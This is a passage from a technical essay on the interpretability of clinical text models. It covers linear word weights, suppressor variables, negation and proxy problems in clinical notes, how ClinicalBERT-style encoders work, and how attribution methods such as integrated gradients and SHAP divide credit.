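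In the simulation, the covariance between each feature and the outcome did just as well as the pattern, and computing it requires no model. Haufe and colleagues prove that for ordinary least-squares regression the two measures are the same up to a constant factor. The two can differ with a penalty or a logistic model, but the pattern still describes one word at a time. A hospital that reads only the pattern learns which words go with a high score, but very little about how the model combines them.

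### Tests with known suppressors

Suppressors also affect methods used to explain more complex models. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of artificial 64-pixel images. They placed the signal on the left of each image and a distractor in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner was therefore unrelated to the correct answer, but a model could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers, applied a range of explanation methods, and used AUROC to score how well each method ranked the pixels related to the answer above the unrelated ones.

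When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, the activation pattern came close to a perfect score. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, both stayed at around 0.6. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, did moderately well. The raw weights also highlighted the upper right corner.

This is good evidence that the methods credit suppressors, but weaker evidence that they are bad methods. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome, and in linear data the pattern measures almost exactly that. They also built a strong suppressor into the images, and they say that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate.

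A mathematical analysis of a two-feature problem, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, gives the same division. The pattern assigns the suppressor exactly zero, while the weights, permutation importance and a common test of faithfulness all assign it some importance. The faithfulness test removes a feature and checks whether predictions get worse. The pain example shows why "scale" passes it:

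| Word | Coefficient | Pattern | Mean squared error without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| scale | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The full model has an error of 0. Setting the coefficient of "scale" to zero changes the score to $S + D$, which differs from $S$ by $D$, so the average squared error rises to 1. The model therefore depends on the word, and an explanation that omitted it would be unfaithful.

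Replacing the linear model with a neural network does not avoid the problem. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) found that LIME, a version of SHAP and gradient methods also assigned importance to a suppressor in a non-linear problem. When they extended the pattern to single predictions of non-linear models, the suppressor's importance fell close to zero.

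### A fact about the model or about the patients

Wilming and colleagues conclude that such examples "refute the widely accepted notion" that linear models are easy to interpret. They imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker that reveals it but has a different normal level in each sex. A good model includes sex to subtract the right baseline, but a clinician who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. Making the model smaller would not help, because it has only two inputs.

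Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which the sign misleads. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, diabetes adds 40 to the reading and each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4, so a patient without diabetes who ate 100 units gets the same average reading as a patient with diabetes who ate nothing. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so the explanation gives carbohydrate a negative effect. Anyone who knows how digestion works will see that breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes, but a reader may not know enough about an unfamiliar abbreviation in a clinical note to notice a similar error.

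The reply is that the weight on "scale" accurately describes the model and misleads only someone who takes it for a fact about patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that explaining the model and explaining the data are both legitimate, and that the choice depends on the use. In their first example, a logistic regression predicts which borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This is the usual contribution, measured from the average instead of from zero. When they reset the features to their averages in that order, the predicted odds of default fell much faster than with a ranking that shared credit among correlated features. An applicant who wants to know what drove the bank's score needs the first ranking.

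Chen and colleagues' second example gave the opposite result. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso model to predict it. The ranking that shared credit among correlated genes found more of the 40, because lasso had dropped some relevant genes in favour of correlated ones. That ranking suits researchers looking for genes to test, who don't care which genes one particular model kept. Chen and colleagues also note that the elastic net can do some of this sharing during training.

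The distinction matters for maintaining a hospital model. Suppose the software vendor changes "pain scale" to "pain score". The count of "scale" drops to zero, the template mentions of "pain" remain, and the model's output changes from $S$ to $S + D$, so every patient with a nursing assessment looks worse. An auditor could have predicted this from the coefficient of −1 for "scale", but not from the pattern, which gives "scale" a value of 0. Anyone who audits the model, edits it or wants to know why a particular score is high needs the coefficients and contributions. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging.

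The pattern is a better guide than the coefficient for a clinician who compares the word list with medical knowledge, because that comparison is about patients. The clinicians in the Toronto interviews wanted to make this kind of comparison. If they saw a large negative weight on "scale", they might reasonably reject a perfect model. Showing the coefficient and the pattern side by side would at least alert them that the word may be there to correct for another word.

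Checking a model for unfair treatment requires looking at both its weights and the correlations between its inputs. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, note that a weight on a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model uses the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features. A weight of zero doesn't rule out unfair treatment either. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, but attributions that account for correlations between inputs still gave it importance because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. Similarly, a model with no weight on "uninsured" could still score uninsured patients differently through words that often occur with it.

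Some evidence suggests that the two readings diverge less often than the constructed examples imply. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals of varying strength to real recordings from some of the electrodes in one patient's brain. Electrodes without an added signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, and never did when the added signal was strong. They concluded that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is hard to know in advance when. If the same pattern holds for clinical notes, the risk of misreading a coefficient is greatest for outcomes that the notes predict only weakly.

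The word "refute" therefore seems too strong. The examples show that readers cannot take a coefficient directly as a fact about patients, even in a model with two inputs. But they don't refute the claim that readers can see exactly how a linear model computes its score, which is what Rudin's argument mainly relies on.

### Why no coefficient is a causal effect

In the earlier worked example, removing the contribution of "hospice" more than halved the predicted risk of death, but leaving out the word does not help a patient live longer. Doctors write "hospice" because they already expect the patient to die, so the word is a consequence of the patient's condition. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn against using explanations of an intensive-care model to choose medications, because a change that improves the model's output may not help the patient.

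Treatment can also reverse the sign of an effect, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern would not have corrected this. Those patients died less often, so "asthma" has a negative covariance with death as well as a negative coefficient.

Holding other words fixed can even hide a real cause. Suppose pneumonia kills only patients whose breathing fails so badly that they need a ventilator, and that the words "pneumonia" and "intubated" perfectly record who has pneumonia and who is on a ventilator. Among patients with the same value for "intubated", pneumonia then makes no difference to the risk of death, and its coefficient is zero if nothing else links it to death. Yet preventing pneumonia would save lives. A researcher estimating the effect of pneumonia would leave "intubated" out of the model, but a bag-of-words model adjusts for every word in its vocabulary, including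 those that record consequences of the disease.

Deciding what to adjust for requires knowing what causes what, which Martin and Haufe argue generally can't be learned from data alone. Their method corrects the breakfast example using a diagram in which diabetes and carbohydrate both affect glucose. Such a diagram is easy to draw for three variables, but nobody has one for the 30,000 words of a hospital's vocabulary.

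## Reading thousands of words as clinical features

A clinician can use a word's weight only after working out what the word's presence implies about the patient. Suppose one triage note reads "denies fever, has chest pain" and another reads "denies chest pain, has fever". A doctor would worry about the first patient's heart and look for an infection in the second. But both notes contain the same five words once each, so a model over single words gives both patients the same score and the same table of contributions. The table is faithful, because the model does add the weight of "fever" to the score of a patient who has no fever, but a doctor can do very little with that information.

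### Words without their context

Turner, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Word2Vec inversion and traditional text classifiers for phenotyping lupus*, looked for lupus patients among 662 people at a rheumatology clinic. They point out that a note ruling out lupus still raises the count of "lupus". It also raises the count of "not", and training can give that word a negative weight to compensate. The negative weight works poorly because, in a weighted sum, "not" or "denies" has the same effect whichever word it negates. Suppose a model of infection has coefficients of 1.0 for "fever", 0.3 for "cough" and −1.0 for "denies". "Denies fever" then adds 0 to the score and "denies cough" adds −0.7, so ruling out the weaker sign of infection lowers the score more.

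Family history causes the same problem, since "mother had lupus" raises the word count as much as a diagnosis does. *Improved Hierarchical Patient Classification with Language Model Pretraining over Clinical Notes* (2019) shows a few discharge summaries that name a disease under "discharge diagnoses" and again somewhere less relevant, such as in a statement that the patient has "no family history" of it. A pretrained neural network responded only to the mention under the diagnoses. The bag-of-words model responded to key words throughout the text and could not tell the two mentions apart.

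A single word can also have several meanings. Ong and colleagues note that "subacute" in a brain scan report can describe a stroke that happened hours or months earlier. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from nursing notes whether patients had described themselves as Black or White. In MIMIC, "difficult" was one of the words that pointed to Black patients. The model has one coefficient for the word, but some of those notes mention a "difficult stick", meaning a patient whose veins are hard to find with a needle, and others contain "very difficult", which may be a complaint about the patient.

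Counts also depend on how clinicians write their notes. According to *Significant and Distinctive n-Grams in Oncology Notes*, most of the cancer clinicians it covered combined templates with their own wording. A template can put "chest pain" or "pain scale" into every note, whatever the patient's answer. If a doctor pastes the same assessment into five daily notes, "pneumonia" reaches a count of five from one judgement, and the table of contributions does not distinguish this from five separate judgements.

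### One finding, several weights

Clinicians also write the same finding in different ways. Horng, Sontag and colleagues (2017), in *Creating an automated trigger for sepsis clinical decision support*, trained linear models to detect infection at triage, using 230,936 visits to a Boston emergency department. They deliberately left misspellings and synonyms uncorrected. These are some of the weights from the model that used vital signs and the chief complaint, the short stated reason for the visit:

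| Finding | Weight | Other form | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| abscess | 1.98 | abcess | 2.05 |
| sore throat | 2.10 | st | 2.09 |
| laceration | −1.26 | lac | −1.34 |

The two forms of each finding have nearly equal weights, although training estimated them separately. Horng and colleagues count this as a strength, since nobody had to write a dictionary of synonyms. The approach probably works less well for rare spellings. Their vocabulary included any word that occurred at least five times, and a penalty on large weights would keep the weight of such a rare word close to zero even if the word named a serious infection.

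The variants take up room in a ranked list, so the ten highest weights that Horng and colleagues report cover only eight findings. They also make the list harder to interpret, because a reader needs to know how people write notes to tell whether to add two weights together. "Ejection" and "fraction" occur together, so their weights must be added to get the effect of the phrase. "Abscess" and "abcess" are alternative spellings, so adding their weights would count the effect twice. The abbreviation "st" is riskier still, because it means sore throat in the triage notes but usually refers to part of the heart's electrical trace in a cardiologist's note. If a hospital reused the triage model on its cardiology ward, the model would wrongly add the sore throat weight of 2.09 when a note mentioned that part of the trace.

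### What the repairs fix, and what they cost

Adding word pairs to the vocabulary separates the two triage notes, since only the first contains "denies fever" and only the second contains "has fever". Pairs don't help with longer lists such as "denies chills, nausea or fever", where "denies" and "fever" are too far apart to form a pair.

Counting word pairs can greatly enlarge a vocabulary, since 30,000 words can form 900 million ordered pairs and, although most never occur, many do. Zhao, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of different feature extraction methods for applicable automated ICD coding*, assigned diagnosis codes to records from two collections, one of 6,947 records and one of only 1,000. Their vocabularies of words and short phrases generally had tens of thousands of entries, which they cut to the 1,000 most strongly associated with any of the codes. Adding word pairs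 may also fail to improve predictions. Adam and colleagues' models predicted race no better with word pairs than with single words.

Horng and colleagues kept the vocabulary smaller by joining only common pairs, such as "chest pain", into single words before counting. They then used a set of rules to tag each negated word, so that "no fever, chills" became "fever_neg" and "chills_neg". In the model over full triage notes, "swelling" had a weight of 0.20 and "swelling_neg" a weight of −0.29. Without the tag, the two would have shared one weight. Tagging can at most double the vocabulary, and theirs came to 15,240 entries. The difficulty is in deciding where a negation ends. In "denies fever, has chest pain", the rules have to stop at "has". Horng and colleagues used a standard tool and added stopping words suited to triage notes.

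Even a correctly tagged word can be hard to interpret. Horng and colleagues also trained a model on 500 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same notes. The topics for car crashes, falls and sports injuries all lower the predicted chance of infection, and all include the tag for "no loss of consciousness" among their typical words. Nurses presumably record that a patient stayed conscious mainly when the patient might have hit their head. A negative weight on that tag would therefore mean that injured patients seldom come in with infections, not that staying conscious rules out infection.

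The most ambitious fix replaces words with medical concepts. The Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, gives all the names of a condition a single identifier, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" become one feature. Weng, Wagholikar and colleagues (2017), in *Medical subdomain classification of clinical notes*, sorted 91,237 notes from Massachusetts General Hospital by medical specialty. The notes contained 145,991 different words, counting variants such as plurals as one word, but only 25,457 concepts. The software that identified the concepts missed some abbreviations and new terms that helped to identify the specialty. Their best linear model used both words and concepts, about 170,000 features in total. Li, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction of 30-day ICU Re-admissions*, used a different mapping tool on discharge summaries with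 a vocabulary of 22,405 words. They suggest that it produced more concepts than words, because it matched one phrase to several concepts.

Mapping also introduces errors. In the lupus study by Turner and colleagues, the software sometimes read "SLE", the usual abbreviation for systemic lupus erythematosus, as St. Louis encephalitis. It read "ER" as endoplasmic reticulum, a structure inside cells, in notes where doctors meant the emergency room. Both mistaken concepts were among the 25 most important. So was a blood test that is one of the official criteria for lupus, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the feature stood for a positive or a negative result. Concepts are harder to check than word counts, which anyone can verify by searching the note. A concept is the software's guess at what the note means, and its medical name can make that guess look more certain than it is.

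### How many weights a person can read

Even if these repairs worked perfectly, the list would be too long to read in practice, since 30,000 weights at five seconds a word would take more than 40 hours. *Identifying features of risk periods for suicide attempts* gives an idea of how many words a clinician can review. From about 41,000 mental-health documents, the researchers extracted the 631 words that best separated the period close to a suicide attempt from a more distant one. A senior clinician reviewed all 631 and removed abbreviations, dates, local place names such as "Southwark", and words that were ambiguous on their own, such as "paper", which could refer to a section of the Mental Health Act or to an occupational therapy activity.

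This limit applies to reviewing the whole model. The list of words for a single prediction is short, since most triage notes in the Horng study had 15 to 30 words.

McInerney and colleagues tried to measure what makes a large word model harder to interpret than a small clinical one. They observed that their TF-IDF model for readmission spread its weight over a great many words, while a model over diagnosis codes concentrated it on the top few. Their measure turns the absolute coefficients into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and then computes the entropy of those shares:

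$$p_j = \frac{e^{|w_j|}}{\sum_k e^{|w_k|}}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

If all $n$ coefficients have the same size, $H$ reaches its maximum of $\ln n$. If one coefficient is far larger than all the others, $H$ is close to 0. For readmission they report 10.30 for the model with 30,000 words and 2.39 for a model with the ten most common diagnosis codes. The gap looks enormous until one compares each value with its maximum:

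| Model | Maximum | Readmission | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 words | 10.31 | 10.30 | 10.27 |
| 1,000 words | 6.91 | 6.84 | 6.24 |
| 100 words | 4.62 | 4.54 | 2.67 |
| 30 words | 3.43 | 3.41 | 1.00 |
| Ten diagnosis codes | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.00 |

The maxima include the intercept as an extra coefficient. McInerney and colleagues must have included it too, because their readmission value for 30 words is 3.41, slightly above $\ln 30 = 3.40$.

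On readmission, both models' weights are almost perfectly uniform by this measure. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives the number of equal weights that would produce the same entropy, which is about 29,700 out of 30,001 for the words and 10.9 out of 11 for the codes, or 99% of the maximum in each case. The difference between the entropies, 10.30 and 2.39, therefore reflects how many features each model has, not how evenly it weights them. McInerney and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the spread "likely an artifact of having many more TF-IDF features".

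For death in hospital, the words and codes do differ in concentration. The same calculation gives the equivalent of 28,900 equal weights out of 30,001 for the words (96%) and 7.4 out of 11 for the codes (67%). But models that use words evidently don't have to spread the weight thinly. The model with 30 words is more concentrated than either, with the equivalent of 2.7 equal weights. On the chest X-ray task, a model with 1,000 words has an average entropy of 1.86, lower than the 3.08 for the 105 features that McInerney and colleagues extracted with a language model.

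Two faults in the measure make even these comparisons doubtful. Since $e^0 = 1$, a word with a coefficient of zero still gets a share. Suppose lasso keeps only ten of 30,000 words and gives each a coefficient of 1. A clinician could check that model in a minute, yet its entropy is 10.31, higher than the value for the readmission model. The entropy also depends on the scale of the coefficients. If the ten coefficients are 10 instead of 1, it drops to 3.63. Dividing every word's value by ten and multiplying every coefficient by ten causes this drop without changing any prediction.

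Dividing each absolute coefficient by the sum of the absolute coefficients, without the exponential, would fix both faults. The ten-word model would then have an entropy of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ at either scale. For a hospital, though, the number of non-zero weights is probably informative enough. Ten diagnosis codes are easier to review than 30,000 words because there are fewer of them. A word model can also be small, though it is then often less accurate.

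### Proxies and habits that word lists have exposed

The best practical argument for word weights is that people have found serious flaws by reading them. When Turner and colleagues first ranked the words that identified lupus patients, some of the top entries reflected the writing styles of lupus researchers, and others were the researchers' identification numbers. These researchers worked with confirmed lupus patients, so their identifiers and writing styles revealed the diagnosis. A model that relied on them would have been useless elsewhere. The team removed most of these terms by hand, but "843identificationremov", left over from an early attempt to de-identify the notes, still ranked 24th. The ranking came from an ensemble of decision trees, not linear weights, and the flaw was visible because each feature was a recognisable word. An encoder trained on the same notes could learn the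 same patterns without showing them in this way.

Staff names caused a similar problem for Weng and colleagues. They had labelled each note with its author's specialty, so a model could predict the label from the author's name alone. They ran de-identification software partly for this reason, but still found a few physicians' first names among the features. Ong and colleagues avoided the risk by deleting names and electronic signatures before counting words.

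Other surprising words are harder to judge. *A computable case definition for patients with SARS-CoV2 testing* lists the words and word pairs that best identified notes reporting a positive or negative COVID-19 test. "Negative" and "COVID negative" top the list for negative notes, but the list also includes "daycare" and "amoxicillin", probably from notes about small children with other infections. The pattern may hold in one clinic during one season, and a clinician who sees "daycare" on the list can at least ask whether it will last.

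The layout of a note can also identify who wrote it. *Is In-hospital Meta-information Useful for Abstractive Discharge Summary Generation?* (2023) trained a model to write discharge summaries. Given the identity of the hospital or physician, the model used symbols such as bullets and punctuation marks more accurately, which suggests that each hospital and physician has a recognisable style. This is only indirect evidence about risk prediction. Discarding punctuation before counting words would remove these clues but keep standard headings and stock phrases. The COVID-19 study instead converted punctuation into words, so "COVID-19" became "covidpunctminusnum". This preserves any clues in the formatting, but in a form that few clinicians would recognise.

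Local habits may partly explain why word lists differ between institutions. Weng and colleagues compared the 200 most important features from Massachusetts General with those from a public collection of sample notes, and only 6.67% were the same. The two collections also contained different kinds of notes, so habits can't explain all of the difference. When Ong and colleagues applied their word-count model for recognising recent strokes at another hospital, its AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.797.

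Adam and colleagues used word weights most systematically. They trained a logistic regression to predict race from nursing notes at two hospitals, the one that supplied the MIMIC data and one at Columbia University in New York. They read the words with the largest weights to find every explicit mention of race, and deleted those terms. At Columbia, where the notes were not de-identified, they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that served as proxies for race. After these deletions, their best model still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.83 at the MIMIC hospital and 0.78 at Columbia.

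The new word lists helped explain why. Some of the words that predicted a patient was Black named conditions more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Among the strongest words for White patients were "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", which describe signs that nurses should record for everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin, though they say their analysis can't establish this. Reading the coefficients led directly to this hypothesis, which is the kind Lipton hoped interpretable models would supply.

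In later experiments by Adam and colleagues, deleting the 25 strongest words for each race lowered the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.73, so much of the information about race lay in weaker words that a list of the strongest would miss. The 42 physicians asked to judge patients' race from ten of the redacted notes also did poorly. They were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

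Finally, Adam and colleagues simulated a hospital that gave a treatment less often to Black patients than to equally eligible White patients. They trained a logistic regression on these decisions, using 54,432 words from the redacted notes and an indicator of eligibility. When the simulated gap in treatment was 30 percentage points, the model recommended the treatment for Black patients nearly 10 points less often. Although all of the model's weights could be inspected, Adam and colleagues warn that an expert shown the important words could not tell which ones conveyed race.

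The word "husband" illustrates the difficulty. Among married women in MIMIC, it appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In a list of words that predict treatment, it would look like a harmless detail about visitors. Adam and colleagues noticed the difference because they had trained a model to predict race. A hospital can do the same with its own notes for any characteristic it records, and the results will be useful even if the model it deploys is an encoder.

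## How a pretrained encoder makes a prediction and how it is explained

An encoder can give the triage notes "denies fever, has chest pain" and "denies chest pain, has fever" different scores, because the numbers it computes for "fever" depend on the words around it. Because those numbers also contain information about the other words, it is hard to work out how much "fever" itself contributed to the score.

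### From subwords to 768 numbers

ClinicalBERT, which Huang and colleagues made by training BERT further on MIMIC notes, first splits the text into tokens. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one, so "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) might become "cardio" and "megaly". A misspelling that is missing from a bag-of-words vocabulary therefore still enters the encoder, in pieces. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors for the token, its position and the segment of text it belongs to. The software also adds an artificial token at the front, which will later serve as a summary of the text.

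Twelve layers then update these vectors. An attention mechanism computes three new vectors from each token's current one, called the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$. How well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$ determines how much of $j$'s value goes into the new vector for $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

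Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for each token $i$ add up to 1. Suppose the text is "denies fever, has", and the scaled matches for "fever" are 2 with "denies", 1 with itself and 0 with "has" (ignoring the comma). The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two-thirds of the new vector for "fever" comes from "denies". The vector would be different in a note containing "has fever", and later layers could use that difference to distinguish a denied fever from a present one.

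Each layer runs 12 of these mechanisms side by side, which makes 144 in all. It joins their outputs, adds the result to the token's earlier vector and passes it through a small neural network. After the last layer, the vector of the artificial token has drawn on the whole text. This is the dense representation $h$, and Huang and colleagues give the predicted probability of readmission as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

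which is logistic regression on 768 numbers. (Their training details actually list a classifier with three layers, so in the model they trained only the very last step is linear.)

The encoder gets most of its weights from pretraining, in which it learns to predict hidden tokens. The original BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, correctly predicts 49.5% of hidden tokens in MIMIC notes, compared with 85.7% for ClinicalBERT.

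### Notes that are too long

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The hospital documents that Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, analysed averaged about 2,000 words. Huang and colleagues therefore cut a patient's notes into $n$ chunks, predicted a probability from each, and combined the highest and the mean:

$$p_{\text{patient}} = \frac{p_{\max} + p_{\text{mean}}\, n/c}{1 + n/c}, \qquad c = 2$$

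The formula uses the maximum because most chunks contain nothing relevant to readmission, and the mean because one chunk may score high by chance. If one chunk scores 0.8 and the others 0.1, a patient with four chunks gets 0.45 and a patient with ten gets 0.28. Huang and colleagues report that the formula did 3–8% better than the mean alone.

Pooling complicates any explanation. With $c = 2$, a small change in the highest-scoring chunk moves the patient's risk three times as much as the same change in any other chunk. The same sentence can therefore affect the prediction more or less depending on where the software cuts the text. The encoder also can't connect a symptom in one chunk with a diagnosis in another.

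Newer encoders avoid most of the cutting. Clinical Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens. *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) doubled that to 8,192 with an encoder pretrained on MIMIC-IV notes, descriptions of medical codes and 40 million abstracts of medical papers. Attention compares every token with every other, so an input 16 times as long as BERT's limit requires 256 times as many comparisons. Clinical ModernBERT computes them in small blocks and never stores the full table, which saves memory without changing the result. A whole discharge summary usually fits, but an explanation then has to divide credit for the prediction among thousands of tokens.

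### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A hospital can freeze the encoder, compute $h$ for every note and train only the classifier on top, or it can fine-tune the encoder, which means training its weights on the outcome as well. Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2022) tried both in *A Multimodal Transformer*, using notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) did the same in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, using Clinical ModernBERT and a slightly different selection of MIMIC-III patients.

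| Encoder | Study | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Lyu and colleagues | 0.649 | 0.829 |
| BioBERT | Lyu and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.843 |
| Clinical BERT | Lyu and colleagues | 0.731 | 0.851 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | Bakumenko and colleagues | 0.831 | 0.876 |

Fine-tuning helped every time, and it helped most where pretraining had included no medical text. Freezing the encoder can make interpretation easier because a hospital with ten prediction tasks has only one set of 768 numbers to understand. Fine-tuning produces a different set for each task, so what someone learned about the numbers in the mortality model may not hold in the readmission model.

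### Why a linear last layer is still unreadable

With logistic regression on top of a frozen encoder, one can look up all 768 weights and compute each one's contribution to a prediction exactly. But a different set of weights would predict just as well.

Take a representation with only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and weights $w = (1, -1)$. The score is $2 - 1 = 1$. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees:

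| | $h$ | $w$ | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | +2 and −1 | 1 |
| Rotated | (0.71, 2.12) | (1.41, 0) | +1 and 0 | 1 |

In the original version, the second number lowers this patient's risk. In the rotated version, the second number is the larger of the two and has no effect at all. Yet the score is the same, and it would be the same for every other patient, because a rotation $R$ leaves all such products unchanged:

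$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w^\top R^\top R\,h = w \cdot h$$

Adding the rotation to the end of the encoder would give a network that makes identical predictions from different numbers. Both versions therefore fit the training outcomes equally well. They also have the same ridge penalty, since the squared weights add up to 2 in each. The lasso penalty is lower for the rotated version because the absolute values of its weights add up to 1.41 rather than 2, but this doesn't make its numbers more meaningful.

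The same algebra applies to word counts. Suppose 2 and 1 are the counts of "hospice" and "fracture". After the rotation, the first feature is 0.71 times the count of "hospice" minus 0.71 times the count of "fracture", and the model predicts exactly as before. Nobody would do this, because the original features are things a person can find in the note. The vocabulary fixes the axes before training starts, while a dense representation has no such fixed axes. Some of its 768 numbers may happen to track something clinical, but somebody would have to show this for each number and for each encoder. (Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find directions in this space that do have a meaning.)

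### Getting back to the words

Since the 768 numbers mean nothing to a clinician, most explanations of encoders skip them and give each input word an attribution, a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. Two toy models help to show how the methods differ. Each has two inputs, which equal 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$f_{\text{either}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{both}} = x_1x_2$$

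The first model gives 1 if either word is present, as a model of infection might do with "sepsis" and "septic". The second gives 1 only if both are present, as a model might do with "chest" and "pain". If a note contains both words, each model gives 1, and the question is how to divide the credit for that output between the two words.

An encoder computes **attention weights** as part of every prediction, so using them as an explanation takes no extra computation. Huang and colleagues gave ClinicalBERT a sentence about a patient with "acute chronic diastolic heart failure", and showed that one of its 144 attention mechanisms put high weight on "acute" and "chronic" for every query token. A high weight doesn't establish that the interaction between two tokens predicts readmission, as they took it to, because it only sets how much of a token's value vector the mechanism passes on, and later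 layers may not use it. Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a word raises or lowers the risk. A reader also has to choose among 144 sets of weights.

One fix is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) does this for the last layer's attention from the summary token, averaged over the attention mechanisms. The sign of the product shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the output, and the product is near zero for weights that barely affect it.

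**Gradient times input** applies the same idea to the tokens themselves. If $x_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$, the attribution is

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient, so $a_i$ is exactly the contribution. In an encoder, the method assumes that the gradient at this note stays constant as the input goes to zero. This assumption fails for $f_{\text{either}}$. When "sepsis" and "septic" are both present, a small change in either one does not change the prediction, because the other is enough. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both attributions, even though the prediction depends entirely on these words.

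**Integrated gradients** deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x^0$, which represents an empty input, to the actual note:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(x^0 + \tfrac{s}{S}(x - x^0)\right)$$

With enough steps $S$, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$. In $f_{\text{either}}$, each word gets an attribution of 0.5. Bakumenko and colleagues used 25 steps and a baseline of only padding tokens, which fill short texts out to a standard length.

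The choice of baseline can change whether a note appears to raise or lower the predicted risk. Suppose the model gives a page of padding a risk of 0.30, a typical patient 0.11 and this patient 0.23. The attributions add up to −0.07 if the baseline is padding, so the note appears to lower the risk, but they add up to +0.12 if the baseline is the typical patient. An absent word in a bag-of-words model also counts as zero, but the score of an empty note is the intercept, which can be read directly from the model. The encoder was not trained to give a sensible risk for padding, or for the vectors halfway between padding and "fever", which don't correspond to any word.

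**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_m z_{mj}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ added to unit $j$. A unit with a relevance of 2 and inputs that added 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. If the inputs added 3 and −2.9 instead, their sum is 0.1, and the unit passes back 60 and −58. Practical versions include a correction to prevent this, so the result depends partly on the correction. Attention is awkward too, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and somebody has to decide how to share the relevance between them. Bakumenko and colleagues preferred integrated gradients partly because it needs no special rules for each type of network.

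**LIME and SHAP** need no access to the network's internals. LIME assumes that a linear model is a fair summary of how the encoder scores copies of this note with words deleted. SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It is the average change in the output when word $i$ joins a subset $T$ of the other words, over all the orders in which the $n$ words could arrive:

$$a_i = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)\right]$$

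Even twenty words have over a million subsets, so in practice the software samples them. Bakumenko and colleagues rejected SHAP because it required too much computation for long notes.

Both methods depend on how the encoder handles text with words removed. Deleting "denies" from "denies fever" produces a note that reports a fever, which is a fair test of what "denies" does. But deleting half the words at random produces text unlike any real note, and the encoder's output for it may have little to do with how it handles real notes. The result also depends on what, if anything, the software puts in place of the deleted words, such as a mask token.

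This is how the methods divide the credit in the toy models:

| Method | Either word is enough | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME (all deletions weighted equally) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

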